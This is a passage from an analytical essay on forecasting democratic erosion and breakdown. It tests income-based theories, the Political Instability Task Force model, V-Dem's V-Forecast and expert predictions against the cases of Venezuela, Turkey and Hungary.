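Przeworski and Limongi's income data end in 1990, so later incomes for the three countries have to be estimated on their scale. Venezuela's income was $6,939 in 1957, under its last dictatorship. After two decades of growth and two of decline, it was probably back near $6,000 by 1998. Treisman puts Turkey's income at $19,000 in 2018, in 2011 dollars. Adjusting for inflation and Turkey's fast growth gives an estimate of $4,000 to $6,000 for 2002, in 1985 dollars. Hungary had reached $5,650 in 1987, while still communist, and had passed the threshold by 2010.

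| | Venezuela, 1998 | Turkey, 2002 | Hungary, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of democracy | About 40 years | About 19 years | 20 years |
| Estimated income, 1985 dollars | Near $6,000 | $4,000–6,000 | Above $6,055 |
| Ten-year risk implied by income | About 8% | About 13% | 4% at most |
| Breakdown, as Treisman dates it | 2006 (Polity), 2008 (Lexical Index) | 2014 (Polity), 2018 (Lexical Index) | 2018 (Freedom House, V-Dem) |

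(The risks come from the breakdown rates in the neighbouring income bands, and for Hungary from the upper limit calculated above. The Lexical Index of Electoral Democracy records when countries meet set electoral standards, such as competitive elections in which nearly all adults can vote.)

An event with an 8% probability happened in Venezuela, which does not by itself refute the theory. A forecaster using the whole structural approach in 1998, instead of the income threshold alone, would also have had reasons to estimate a higher probability. Incomes had been falling, and Przeworski and Limongi found that democracies broke down at a rate of 5.2% a year after income fell, compared with 1.6% after it grew. Treisman's list of breakdowns shows that Venezuela had already lost its Free rating from Freedom House once, in 1992, the year of Chávez's failed coup. *Level of Development and Democracy*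 found that income had only a modest effect on the likelihood of democracy in Latin America between 1945 and 1996.

Venezuela narrowly broke Riedl's second rule, since its democracy was 51 years old on the Lexical Index when it failed. Svolik's distinction fits the case well, because the 2002 coup collapsed within days and the elected president did the lasting damage, in a presidential system with a lot of oil. But Svolik published the distinction in 2014, using data that already included Chávez.

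Turkey never counted as safe under these theories. It was a middle-income democracy that, by Polity's measure, had broken down in 1954, 1971 and 1980. In Treisman's models, each past breakdown multiplies the hazard by about four using Polity and about three using V-Dem, but has no clear effect using the other two indices. Treisman still calls the 2014 breakdown anomalous given Turkey's income and state capacity, and suggests that the country's history may explain it. As in Venezuela, the theory was fairly accurate about coups, since the 2016 attempt failed.

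Hungary is a problem for the claim that rich democracies are certain to survive. Its income was above the threshold, and it had no earlier breakdown on Treisman's list, a parliamentary system and no oil wealth. No structural variable marked it as at risk. Whether it refutes Przeworski and Limongi depends on whether Hungarian democracy broke down, because they classified each country as either a democracy or a dictatorship. Neither Polity nor the Lexical Index records a breakdown in Hungary in Treisman's data, and the government's defeat in April 2026 also suggests that there was none. If Hungary stayed a democracy throughout, the theory is not refuted, but it counts a democracy as surviving even if it loses much of what people value about democracy.

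These three countries can't show whether the theories were right, because we picked them for having gone wrong. A theory that gives each of many democracies a few per cent chance of failing will seem wrong if we look only at the ones that failed. A fair test has to count all the democracies, including those that survived.

### Treisman's estimates of the risk

Treisman's models estimate each democracy's yearly risk of breakdown from its income, growth, years of democracy, past breakdowns and several other characteristics. On the Polity measure, doubling a country's income cuts the risk by about a third, other things equal, and each extra percentage point of growth cuts it by about 8%.

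Treisman also fitted simpler models, with only income and state capacity, to data up to 1999, then added up the predicted risks of failure for all democracies from 2000 to 2018. Using Polity, the models predicted 22 breakdowns, and 22 happened. They predicted 24 losses of Free status, compared with 22 actual losses, and 30 breakdowns on the Lexical Index, compared with 31 actual breakdowns. Treisman concludes that recent backsliding was "baked in" because the democracies created after the Cold War were poorer than the older ones, so more of them were bound to fail.

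With V-Dem's data, however, the same approach predicted 19 breakdowns, and 40 happened. If breakdowns were independent, a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 times. They aren't independent, but the miss is still large. Adding growth, the starting level of democracy, its age and past breakdowns raises the prediction to 46, which is close, but the second model's fit is less persuasive because the first missed by half. This was also easier than real forecasting, because the models used each country's actual income in every later year, which nobody knew in 1999.

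Using the latest data then available, Treisman's full models put the yearly chance of the United States falling below the democracy threshold at about 1 in 2,500 on Polity, 1 in 1,400 on V-Dem and 1 in 5 million on the Lexical Index. The chance of losing Free status was about 1 in 170. In the Polity data, no democracy had ever failed when its estimated risk was as low as the American one. Germany's risk in 1932 was 115 times higher. Chile's in 1972, the year before its coup, was only 11%, and the American economy would have had to shrink by 62% in a year for the American risk to reach that level.

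The risk is 1 in 5 million only if the model is right, and it might not be. If there is a 1% chance that the true yearly risk is 1%, that possibility alone adds a risk of 1 in 10,000, which is 500 times the model's estimate. Any very small probability from a statistical model has this weakness, and it is worst where the data contain no past failures of similar countries.

The American forecasts have a mixed record so far. Treisman also estimated the hazard of the United States ceasing to be a liberal democracy on V-Dem's scale and described it, like the others, as extremely low. V-Dem recorded that change in 2025, although the forecasts about V-Dem's lower threshold and Freedom House's Free rating have not yet failed. Polity's coders had already classed the country as a non-democracy in 2020. Treisman rejected that coding as inconsistent with Polity's own criteria. He may well be right, but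 this means the verdict on the model depends partly on overruling the index.

Treisman also updates the income rule, finding that, leaving aside foreign occupations, no democracy had failed above about $26,000 per head, in 2011 dollars, or after more than 52 years. Przeworski and Limongi's ceiling of $6,055 is roughly $12,700 in the same dollars, adjusting only for US inflation. So the ceiling about doubled in 24 years, and Hungary set the new one in 2018. A rule of the form "no democracy has ever failed above X" can always be made to fit the past by raising X after each exception, so it is a poor guarantee that the next democracy above X will survive.

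### What the replies change

Kaufman's *Backsliding and Democratic Resilience* (2025) calls the optimistic reading "not wrong" but incomplete, because it counts only outright breakdowns. Kaufman lists 24 democracies that have seriously backslid since the 1970s. Twelve became electoral autocracies, including Venezuela, Turkey and Hungary. The other twelve, including the United States, Poland and South Korea, did not, so a count of breakdowns leaves them out. Kaufman also notes that Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way, who argue that democracy has been surprisingly resilient, exempt very poor countries and rich petrostates from their argument. The second exemption would exclude Venezuela, but they made it in 2023, after Venezuela had become an electoral autocracy.

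*How democracies prevail* (2021) offers forecasters a more useful reply. Using the episodes of decline described earlier, it examines separately which democracies start to decline and which of those then break down. Richer democracies are less likely to start declining, but once a decline is under way, income makes no detectable difference to whether they break down. Strong judicial constraints on the executive are associated with better odds at both stages. Of 84 completed episodes since 1900, only 19 ended with democracy intact.

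On this evidence, an analyst who saw Hungary's decline begin in 2010 or 2011 should have stopped treating its wealth as protection and started watching its courts. The base rate would have gone from a fraction of 1% a year to a 77% chance of breakdown. An analyst at the time could not have been that confident, though, because the 77% excludes declines that stopped before they were large enough to count as episodes.

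*Why Democracies Survive* reaches nearly the opposite result, probably also because of the choice of threshold. It covers 1920 to 2019, defends the view that economic development protects democracies, and finds that backsliding democracies have survived more often than they have broken down. Kaufman's list, at 12 out of 24, falls in between. A forecaster using any of these rates has to check that the decline in question is as severe as the declines used to calculate the rate.

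The Carnegie Endowment (2022) considered several other broad explanations for democratic backsliding, including inequality, weak growth, social media, and Russian and Chinese support for autocrats. It judged that, across the full range of backsliding countries, these were facilitating conditions more than core drivers. Such conditions can be present in dozens of countries for decades, so they help forecasters identify vulnerable places but give them little idea of when backsliding will happen.

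### A structural forecast with a deadline

Most of these results came from fitting models to events that had already happened. In 2007, however, Richard Cincotta and a colleague at the US National Intelligence Council used countries' age structures to make forecasts for 2010 to 2020. Cincotta later graded the forecasts in *Predicting the Rise and Demise of Liberal Democracy* (2021).

They argue that countries with very young populations struggle to provide enough schools and jobs, and have more armed conflict. As birth rates fall and the median age passes about 26, a larger share of people are of working age, families can save more, and democracy has a better chance of lasting. They used United Nations population projections in a simple statistical model, and counted a country as a liberal democracy if Freedom House rated it Free.

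| Forecast for 2010–2020 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| At least one of Morocco, Algeria, Tunisia, Libya and Egypt becomes Free | Right: Tunisia did, in 2014 |
| At least one of Ecuador, Colombia and Venezuela becomes Free | Wrong: none did, and Venezuela fell to Not Free |
| Benin, Ghana and Mali all lose their Free rating | Nearly right: Mali and Benin did, Ghana did not |

Cincotta judges that the forecasts did "surprisingly well", though only one of the three came true if they are graded strictly. The Tunisian forecast was difficult, since most regional experts had dismissed the idea and Tunisia was the only country with more than five million people to become Free and stay Free during the decade. Experts on Latin America found the South American forecast quite plausible, but it failed. The West African forecast was also better than its one miss suggests, because Senegal and Sierra Leone became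 Free in 2012 and then lost the rating, as the theory would predict for such young populations.

This score is limited evidence because Cincotta graded the forecasts himself. The forecasts also gave no probabilities, only predictions about groups of countries, so they can't receive a Brier score. Tunisia's success was short-lived, as its president dismissed the government in July 2021, weeks before Cincotta's assessment appeared.

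The theory did poorly on the three countries here. Its forecast for Venezuela was wrong, although it briefly looked right after the opposition won the 2015 legislative election. Cincotta places Hungary among the countries with mature populations, where the theory predicted that democracy would be fairly secure, and lists its loss of Free status among the weaknesses that the forecasters had not foreseen. Serbia, Montenegro and Ukraine also lost Free status in the same decade. Like the theory based on income, this one was much better at identifying fragile democracies than at identifying danger in supposedly sturdy ones.

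### Public support as an early warning

Public opinion might signal trouble better than a democracy's income and age, which may change too slowly. In 2017 Roberto Foa and Yascha Mounk argued that falling support for liberal democracy, especially among the young, threatened democracy in the West. If they were right, surveys would show the danger before any government acted on it. Critics replied that young people have always been more ambivalent about democracy and become less so as they age.

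One broad test supported the idea. As Treisman recounts, Christopher Claassen combined answers to 52 survey questions asked in many countries between 1988 and 2017 to measure support for democracy. He then compared each country's support with its V-Dem liberal democracy score a year later. A lasting fall in support of one standard deviation, roughly what Nicaragua experienced between 1996 and 2004, was associated with an eventual fall of 8 to 12 points in the V-Dem score on a 100-point scale.

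Treisman then reran the analysis separately for each type of regime. The relationship was strong among electoral democracies but practically zero among liberal democracies, the countries Foa and Mounk worried about. In the United States, Poland, Hungary and Spain, four of the five liberal democracies with the largest declines between 2000 and 2017, support tended to be higher when the quality of democracy was lower. Greece was the exception, and Treisman attributes the apparent fall in Greek support to a change in which polls the data used.

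Public support would have been little help to a forecaster watching Hungary, Venezuela or Turkey. Between 2000 and about 2017, its correlation with the liberal democracy score was −0.88 in Hungary and −0.85 in Venezuela, so support tended to rise as the score fell. In Turkey the correlation was positive, as the theory predicts, but weak, at 0.41. India and Thailand, at 0.90 and 0.84, fit the theory much better.

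These correlations are poor evidence that support for democracy causes erosion. They come from fewer than 20 yearly observations per country, and two series that each drift steadily will often correlate strongly by chance. People may also value democracy more once they see it under threat, in which case rising support would be a late effect of erosion. The favourable results also benefit from hindsight, as V-Dem's scores do. Many countries went years between surveys, and Claassen's method filled in the missing years using polls from both before and after, so a score for 2010 could depend partly on a 2013 poll.

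## Statistical early-warning models

Income, age and opinion polls help to show which democracies are fragile, but officials planning for trouble need to know each country's risk of a crisis by a given date. Early-warning models are designed to provide this. Researchers use past crises to estimate how strongly each measurable feature of a country was associated with a crisis soon afterwards, then use those estimates to score every country today. Anyone can later compare the scores with what happened.

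### The Political Instability Task Force model

The best-known model comes from the Political Instability Task Force, a CIA-funded group of American academics and analysts. Goldstone, Bates and colleagues published it in 2010 in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*. It forecasts civil wars as well as political breakdowns.

Goldstone and colleagues first listed every episode of instability between 1955 and 2003 in countries with more than 500,000 people. An episode could be a civil war with at least 1,000 deaths, a genocide or mass killing of political opponents, or what the Task Force calls an "adverse regime change". This is a much bigger event than V-Dem's similarly named "adverse regime transition". It usually means that a democracy's score on the 21-point Polity scale fell by six or more points within three years. It also includes the collapse of central authority, as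 in Somalia in the early 1990s, and takeovers by radical revolutionaries, as in Iran in 1979. Events less than five years apart in the same country counted as one episode. This gave 141 episodes in about 7,500 country-years (one country in one year), so an episode began in 1.9% of them.

To find out what preceded these episodes, Goldstone and colleagues borrowed a method from medicine, where researchers compare people who had a heart attack with similar people who did not. For an African country whose episode began in 1969, for example, they randomly picked three African countries that had been stable from at least 1965 to 1971, then compared all four as they were in 1967, which gave the model a two-year lead time. After excluding countries without usable data from two years earlier, they had 117 onsets and 351 stable controls. They drew the controls three times to check that the results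 held.

They tried many variables and kept four: regime type, infant mortality, armed conflict in at least four neighbouring countries, and state discrimination against a minority. The table shows how much each one multiplied the odds of instability, with the other three held constant.

| Feature | Any instability | Adverse regime change |
|---|---|---|
| Partial democracy with factionalism | 37 | 157 |
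| Partial autocracy | 6.4 | 17 |
| Partial democracy without factionalism | 6.2 | 13 |
| Full democracy | 2.7 (not significant) | 3.5 (not significant) |
| High infant mortality | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| Conflict in four or more neighbours | 22 | 1.1 (not significant) |
| State discrimination | 1.9 | 0.6 (not significant) |

(The first four rows compare each regime with a full autocracy. The infant mortality row compares a country at the 75th percentile with one at the 25th.)

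A partial democracy chooses its leader in competitive elections, but the elections are not fully free or political participation is not fully open. Factionalism is Polity's term for polarised, winner-take-all competition between blocs. Partial democracy combined with factionalism is clearly dangerous, although the figure of 157 is very imprecise, with a 95% interval from 21 to 1,164.

The political scientist James Vreeland objected that Polity's coders judge whether a country is factional partly by its low-level political violence, so the model might be using violence to predict violence. Goldstone and colleagues added direct measures of violence and protest to the model, and the effect of regime type barely changed. That is a good answer to Vreeland's objection, but hindsight could still have affected the coding. A coder who knows that a country collapsed in 1998 may rate its politics in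 1996 as more factional than a coder in 1996 would have.

### What "over 80% accuracy" meant

Goldstone and colleagues set the model's threshold so that it misclassified onsets and stable cases at about the same rate. At that threshold, the model classified just over 80% of each correctly, and about 88% for adverse regime changes alone. Of the cases with scores in the top tenth, 87% went on to have an episode.

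The 87% comes from a sample in which one case in four was an onset, compared with about one in fifty in the real world, so it is not the precision to expect in practice. The controls were also unusually clear cases, because each had to be stable for years before and after.

A second test was much closer to real forecasting. For each year from 1995 to 2004, Goldstone and colleagues estimated the weights using only earlier data, ranked all eligible countries, and treated the top fifth as alarms.

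| | Instability began | Stayed stable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top fifth of risk | 18 | 233 | 251 |
| Everyone else | 3 | 992 | 995 |
| Total | 21 | 1,225 | 1,246 |

The model caught 18 of 21 onsets (85.7%), including 14 in the top tenth of its risk ranking. Its precision was 7%, so about 13 of every 14 alarms were false. The earlier worked example showed the same problem with a more common event. The ranking was still very informative, since a country in the top fifth had 24 times the risk of a country outside it. Overall accuracy means little here, because a forecaster who never raised an alarm would have been right in 98% of country-years.

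The test was also only partly out-of-sample. The weights came from earlier years, but Goldstone and colleagues had chosen the four variables and defined the regime types using data up to 2003, so only four of the 21 onsets were new to them. The model placed three of those four in the top fifth, which is encouraging, but four onsets are a very small sample.

The model identifies which countries are at risk better than it predicts when an episode will begin. By its estimates, nearly half of the countries that enter the top tenth have an episode within five years, and nearly 70% within ten. Using data from four years before an onset, instead of two, lowered its accuracy only to 75%. Regime type and infant mortality usually change slowly, so a country can stay in the top tenth for a long time before an episode begins.

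### Six points in three years

How would this model have handled the three countries? Much depends on the six-point rule.

Hungary's democratic erosion did not meet the model's rule, which requires a drop of more than four points in a country's Polity score. Polity's highest score is +10 and its threshold for democracy is +6, so a country that stays a democracy can lose at most four points. Treisman's Polity data show no breakdown in Hungary, so the new constitution, the media council and the redrawn districts together lowered its score by no more than that. Goldstone and colleagues also class all members of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries that Hungary joined in 1996, as full democracies. Because Hungary had low infant mortality, the model would have ranked it near the bottom for risk in 2010, and that forecast would have been correct by the model's own definition.

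Venezuela's Polity score first fell below the threshold in 2006, according to Treisman, so by the same arithmetic the country lost at most four points during Chávez's first seven years in office. Yet Goldstone and colleagues use Venezuela in the early 2000s as an example of factionalism and list it as a partial democracy, which is the most dangerous combination in their model. Venezuela is not among the 21 onsets from 1995 to 2004, so any alarm the model raised about it in that decade is one of the 233 false ones. The country had lost at least nine points by the time its score reached −3, the figure given earlier, and it probably met the rule at some point after 2005.

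The Task Force lists a single long episode in Turkey from 1980 to 2000, so the model would not have issued a forecast for the country in those years. Treisman dates Turkey's fall below Polity's threshold to 2014, so neither the 2010 court referendum nor the crushing of the Gezi protests in 2013 could have counted. Turkey's later fall to −4, a loss of at least ten points, probably did count.

The rule also covers elected leaders. The Political Instability Task Force's case list (2018) includes Belarus from 1995, where President Lukashenko sent troops into parliament; Cambodia in 2017, where the government had the main opposition party dissolved; and Bangladesh in 2018, where a court convicted the opposition leader months before an election. But the rule can miss gradual erosion, because a six-point drop in a country's score that would qualify if it happened in a single year may not qualify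 if it takes five.

A definition limited to sudden collapses is poorly suited to detecting democratic erosion, but it seems reasonable for a government worried about wars and refugees. Sudden collapses are the ones most likely to produce both, and coders can agree on when they happened.

### The model after 2004

*The Future is a Moving Target* (Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues, 2019) tested the model on later years, from 2005 to 2014. The top fifth of predicted risk contained only 35.3% of the onsets, compared with 85.7% in the original test. The lower figure is consistent with 6 of 17 onsets.

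With so few onsets, both shares are uncertain. The 95% interval is 64% to 97% for 18 out of 21, and 14% to 62% for 6 out of 17. The decline is probably real, because if onsets are independent and the model's true success rate was the same in both decades, a difference this large would arise by chance only about 0.2% of the time. The later result is also hard to distinguish from no skill, since picking a fifth of the countries at random would catch 6 or more of 17 onsets about one time in ten.

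The most conspicuous onsets of the later decade were the Arab uprisings, which broke out in autocracies. The model rates full autocracy as the safest category, so it was poorly suited to identifying a country like Libya or Syria as at risk. But Bowlsby and colleagues found that the uprisings do not fully explain the decline. The Task Force's list for the same decade also includes a mutiny that became a civil war in Chad, a military-backed state of emergency in Bangladesh and ethnic violence in China's Xinjiang region. Goldstone and colleagues include China among their examples of full autocracies.

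Bowlsby and colleagues also found that the model's performance varied a lot over time and peaked in 1995–2004, the decade of the original test, which suggests that the first result was partly luck. Pooling the two decades gives 24 of 38 onsets, or 63%, which may be a fairer guide to what the model could do than either decade's figure alone.

Bowlsby and colleagues found similar problems in two other models. Erica Chenoweth and Jay Ulfelder's 2017 model used structural conditions to predict where nonviolent uprisings would start. Chenoweth also co-wrote the retest. A 2013 model by Håvard Hegre and colleagues predicted the start and continuation of armed conflicts up to 2050. Because similar problems appeared in models of three different kinds of event, one unlucky choice of variables is a less likely explanation, and Bowlsby and colleagues conclude that the causes of instability change over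 time.

They also question Goldstone and colleagues' inference from their model's success that political institutions matter more than economic conditions. If the success was partly specific to one decade, it is weaker evidence for that view, and the case against the income theories in the previous section is also weaker than it seemed.

### A simpler model on the same data

The original model may still have been overfitted, meaning it picked up accidents of its data along with lasting patterns. Baillie, Howe and colleagues (2021) give some evidence on this in *Explainable models for forecasting the emergence of political instability*. They built a smaller model from the Task Force's data, choosing its variables using forecasts made as of 1975 to 1999 and testing it on 2000 to 2015. The three variables they chose were regime type, infant mortality and years since the last episode.

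They graded it by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is roughly the average precision as the threshold falls from very strict to very lenient. A random ranking scores about the base rate, here 2%, so unlike AUROC, AUPRC doesn't make models of rare events look better than they are.

The one-year model scored 0.108 in the earlier period and 0.078 in the later one, a drop of more than a quarter but well within the interval of 0.04 to 0.18 that Baillie and colleagues had calculated beforehand. They take this as a sign that the model is not overfitted and will stay reliable. The claim that it will stay reliable seems too confident, because the model could have lost half its skill and still scored within that interval, and because the later period mixes the good years before 2005 with the bad ones after. The model also tended to predict too many crises in the countries it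 ranked as riskiest, perhaps because instability has become less common since the 1960s.

Adding variables did not improve the forecasts. When Baillie and colleagues let a standard statistical procedure choose the variables, it kept 11 on average, a different set each time, and its one-year forecasts for the later period scored only 0.038. Goldstone and colleagues likewise found that neural networks did not do substantially better than their four-variable model.

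A small model's forecasts are also easier to explain. Baillie and colleagues' two-year model gave the Central African Republic a 30% risk in 2002, and a rebel general took power there in March 2003. Recalculating the forecast as if the country had been a full democracy lowers the risk to 3%, so most of the estimated risk came from regime type. The model gave Côte d'Ivoire a 10% risk in 2000, mainly because of infant mortality, and a civil war began there in 2002. Infant mortality is probably a proxy for general poverty, since it correlates with income and life expectancy.

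Nobody has updated the original model's discrimination variable since 2009. The Center for Systemic Peace's public case list ends in 2018, so extending the test beyond that year would require coding new cases.

### Forecasting irregular leadership changes

The Task Force also sponsored the forecasts in *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* (Beger, Dorff and Ward, 2014), which predicted when a leader would lose power in a way that breaks the country's laws or conventions. Such changes include coups, successful rebellions and resignations under pressure from protesters. An irregular leadership change is not necessarily a regime change. The data include the Malian president whom soldiers overthrew in 2012, but also Romania's prime minister Emil Boc, who resigned that year during protests over austerity, without a change of regime.

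Beger and colleagues' monthly data covered up to 168 countries from March 2001 to March 2014 and included 45 of these events. That is an average of fewer than two every six months, or a six-month base rate of about 1% per country.

Most countries are in no real danger of a coup in any given month, but an ordinary model assumes that every country will have one eventually. Beger and colleagues instead used split-population models, which estimate separately whether a country is at risk at all and, if it is, how soon a coup will come. This resembles Svolik's distinction between consolidated and fragile democracies. Suppose a country has a 20% chance of being in the at-risk group, and countries in that group have a 1% monthly hazard. Its risk over six months is then 0.2 × (1 − 0.99⁶), or about 1.2%. Slow-changing factors such as wealth and regime type mostly inform the first estimate, and signs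 of trouble such as rising protest inform the second.

They built seven of these models on different themes, including protest, internal conflict, contagion from other countries and the leader's characteristics. They then averaged their forecasts, giving more weight to models that had predicted better and contributed something the others did not.

The forecasts for April to September 2014 went to the Task Force on 8 May. The five countries with the highest risks were Ukraine, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Yemen, Egypt and Thailand. The Thai army took power on 22 May. Thailand had ranked fourth, the forecasters reported that day in *The coup in Thailand and progress in forecasting* (Predictive Heuristics, 2014). The forecast was a success because it was made in advance with a deadline, and five countries picked at random would include such an event only about 5% of the time. But Thailand was not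 a very surprising pick, because it had already had months of protest and more than a dozen coups or coup attempts in its history.

The next example, covering January to June 2015, went less well. The highest forecast risks were 5.8% for Burkina Faso, 5.5% for Egypt, 4.4% for Ukraine and 3.8% for India, and none of the four had an irregular change in those months. Yemen had dropped out of the top five, but in January its president, Abdrabbuh Mansur Hadi, resigned under pressure from Houthi rebels who had seized the capital. He withdrew his resignation a month later. The forecasters called their review *When forecasting goes wrong (maybe)*. The "maybe" is fair because it is debatable whether and when Hadi lost power.

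If the model's probabilities were right, all four countries would stay quiet 82% of the time, so the fact that they did is not evidence against the model. Even for the riskiest country in the world, distinguishing a true risk of 6% from one of 3% would take many half-years of data.

In *Lessons from near real-time forecasting of irregular leadership changes*, Ward and Beger (2017) report that they issued new forecasts every month during 2015, between five days and two weeks into each six-month window. Forecasts issued this early can't benefit from hindsight, unlike tests that use data coded years later. But they depend on machine-coded news reports, and the volume of recorded events has varied so much over time that Ward and Beger had to make further changes when they extended their data back to the 1990s.

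Jay Ulfelder published yearly coup forecasts for 2012 to 2015. Predictive Heuristics continued the idea with forecasts for 161 countries in 2017, partly because Turkey's attempted coup in 2016 had surprised so many people. Neither series included forecasts for 2016.

### V-Forecast

V-Dem's system, V-Forecast, comes closest to forecasting democratic erosion. It forecasts adverse regime transitions within two years, and a fall of one level is enough to count as a transition. The choice of what to forecast affects which events in the three countries a forecaster could have got right.

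| Target | Venezuela | Turkey | Hungary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task Force's adverse regime change | Not before 2006, probably later | Not from 2000 to 2013, probably later | No |
| Irregular leadership change | Probably the two-day removal of Chávez in 2002 and the capture of Maduro in 2026 | No, because the 2016 coup failed | No, because Orbán lost an election |
| V-Dem's fall from democracy to autocracy | Yes, date not established | 2014 | 2018 |

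(The entries apply each definition to the events and dates given earlier. The Hungarian entry in the first row covers the years in Treisman's data.)

V-Forecast gives more than 400 variables to three algorithms. The first is a logistic regression with a penalty that shrinks the weights of unhelpful variables, often to zero. The second is a random forest, the decision-tree method that Weitzel and colleagues used. The third also uses decision trees but grows them one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. The V-Dem Institute takes a simple average of the three risk estimates because the algorithms make somewhat different mistakes, which averaging partly cancels.

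V-Dem tested the system by imitating live use. It trained the models on data from 1970 to 2009, used data from 2010 to forecast 2011 and 2012, then moved forward a year and repeated the process. The combined model had an AUROC of 0.85, as reported earlier, and an AUPRC of 0.45, compared with an AUPRC of 0.04 for a forecaster who knows only the base rate.

That is about eleven times the base rate, while Baillie and colleagues' one-year model reached about five times in its better period. But the two aren't directly comparable, and V-Dem's target may be easier to predict. A country just above the line between two levels needs only a small decline to cross it, and a model with V-Dem's scores among its inputs can identify such countries. The test also used the 2022 edition of the data throughout, so it benefited from hindsight, and real forecasts would probably do somewhat worse.

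V-Dem's *The Predicting Adverse Regime Transitions (PART)* reports that 75% of the published risk scores lay between 3.8% and 5.6%, so the forecast for most countries hardly differed from the base rate. With scores this close together, V-Dem treats a 10% risk of one country becoming a closed autocracy in 2019 or 2020 as significant, and looks for reasons in the V-Dem indices that had fallen most sharply. But V-Dem warns against reading its charts causally, because it is hard to tell which variables drive a prediction in models this complex. An official can see more clearly why a country is on the list from Baillie and colleagues' three variables.

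Nobody appears to have published an evaluation of the country risk estimates that V-Dem issued for 2019 to 2023. The test scores cover 2010 to 2019 and are reconstructions, so they can't substitute for one. An evaluation would be useful but wouldn't settle much, because two separate two-year windows would contain only about 14 transitions at the usual rate. With 14 events, an AUROC of 0.85 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.72 to 0.98. The evaluator would also have to choose which edition of V-Dem's data to use for the outcomes.

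The system also came too late to forecast the cases that matter most here. Morgan and colleagues introduced it in 2019 and cited Hungary as an example of the transitions it was meant to forecast. By then Hungary and Turkey were already electoral autocracies in V-Dem's data, so the only further step down was to a closed autocracy, which neither had become by the end of 2025. The latest forecasts on V-Dem's forecasting site cover 2022–2023, so there is none for the American transition of 2025, which would have been an excellent test.

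V-Dem's second tool, the Democratic Space Barometer, is meant to forecast changes that the four levels are too coarse to capture. It divides democratic life into six areas, including elections, information and freedom of association, and estimates the chance of a substantial improvement or decline in each over two years. The V-Dem Institute says it uses 12 random forests, two for each area. Serious damage to the media could count as an event even if the country stayed at the same level, so the tool would have been well suited to Hungary after 2010. The published forecasts are for 2020 and 2021.

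### Newer systems

*Forecasting Regime Breakdown*, which Vilde Djuve presented in 2025, forecasts regime change in the strict sense. Its models produce monthly forecasts for every country over the following three years, both for breakdowns in general and for four specific kinds: coups, self-coups, popular uprisings, and liberalisation guided by the rulers themselves. Djuve and co-authors start with a model that uses a small set of predictors earlier research had identified as important, compare it with models built on particular themes, and then combine the models.

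The separate category for self-coups is a clear improvement. Powell and Thyne exclude them, and they don't count as irregular leadership changes because the leader stays in place. The project also covers more than 2,000 regime changes, compared with 141 episodes for the Task Force and 45 events for Beger and colleagues. But many of the project's cases are from the nineteenth century, and it isn't clear that they will help forecast the 2020s, since even a model fitted to 1955–1994 could lose accuracy after 2004. Djuve and co-authors call their models high-performing, but the conference abstract gives no accuracy figures. A slow takeover without a decisive date may also be hard to fit into any of the four categories.

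Other forecasters have chosen narrower events, such as violence around elections. *Forecasting Electoral Violence* (Randahl, Leis and colleagues, 2024) tested such forecasts on the years 2014 to 2023. Randahl, Leis and Gåsste (2025) updated a related system for the Kofi Annan Foundation in *Electoral Vulnerability Index 2025*. It gives each country a yearly forecast based on V-Dem's data, World Bank indicators and a survey of how governments and parties use the internet. These forecasts should be easier to grade than forecasts of democratic erosion, because elections have known dates and people usually notice violence when it happens. But they would have given little warning of the erosion in Hungary, where Fidesz changed the rules through parliament and elections stayed peaceful.

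## What experts expected, and how their probabilities scored

Some country experts warned of democratic erosion early, but the prevailing view among them of Venezuela, Turkey and Hungary was much more optimistic than events later justified. Experts should be able to warn of erosion earlier than a model built on infant mortality and past coups, because they notice things that no dataset contains, such as which judges a new government is about to replace.

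### What specialists said about the three countries

Venezuela held competitive elections throughout the 1960s and 1970s while the military took power in most of South America, and scholars came to treat Venezuela as an exception. In 1981, the political scientist Peter Merkl suggested that its route might be the only one to a democratic future for developing countries.

Specialists had largely dropped this view before Chávez won. Troops killed hundreds of people during riots over price rises in 1989, and officers attempted two coups in 1992. In 1994 Daniel Levine, whose earlier work had helped establish the favourable view, published the article *Goodbye to Venezuelan Exceptionalism*. The same year, Michael Coppedge argued in *Strong Parties and Lame Ducks* that the two main parties controlled so much of public life that citizens had few other ways to be heard. Both were right that the system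 was in trouble, but an analyst reading them in 1994 would probably have worried about another coup rather than an elected president packing the supreme court.

Optimism about Turkey peaked after its democratic decline had started, according to the dates Maerz and colleagues assigned in hindsight. Vali Nasr's *The Rise of "Muslim Democracy"* (2005) treated Erdoğan's AKP as a leading example of a religious party that elections had made more moderate. During the Arab uprisings of 2011, politicians and commentators regularly cited Turkey as a model for Egypt and Tunisia.

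The dissenters warned early but disagreed about what the danger was. In 2009 Gareth Jenkins published a long study of the Ergenekon case, a mass prosecution of alleged coup plotters, and found the indictments full of contradictions. In June 2011 *The Economist* urged Turks to vote for the opposition, arguing that a bigger majority would let Erdoğan rewrite the constitution alone. Other critics had said since 2002 that the AKP would impose Islamic law. They were right to distrust Erdoğan, but a forecasting question about Islamic law would have resolved no.

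Hungary looked the safest of the three. The European Commission concluded in 1997 that Hungary's institutions were stable and guaranteed the rule of law, and political scientists commonly called its democracy consolidated. But in October 2007, partly in response to riots in Budapest the year before, the *Journal of Democracy* published a set of articles on whether East-Central Europe was backsliding. In January 2011, eight months after Orbán took office, the economist János Kornai wrote in a Hungarian newspaper that the country had already become an autocracy. V-Dem's data date that change to 2018, seven years later. Whether Kornai recognized the change early or declared it too soon depends mostly on how much weight one gives to courts and how much to elections.

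### Why famous misses prove little

Experts have also failed to foresee moves toward democracy. In 1984 Samuel Huntington, one of the best-known political scientists of the time, put the likelihood of democratic development in Eastern Europe at "virtually nil" (cited in Johansson 2023, *Demo- eller autokratisering av politiska system*). Poland held a partly free election five years later, and Hungary a fully free one in 1990. Huntington argued that Soviet power would prevent democracy whatever the local conditions, which described the situation in 1984 well. He considered that the Soviet Union might weaken drastically or stop opposing democracy there, but thought both unlikely.

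Henry Rowen of Stanford was too optimistic about democracy in China. In 1996 he forecast that China would be a democracy by about 2015. In 2007 he revised this to "partly free" by 2015 and a full democracy by 2025, and in 2011 he said that China might take until 2017 to become partly free if its growth slowed. Freedom House has never moved China out of its lowest category.

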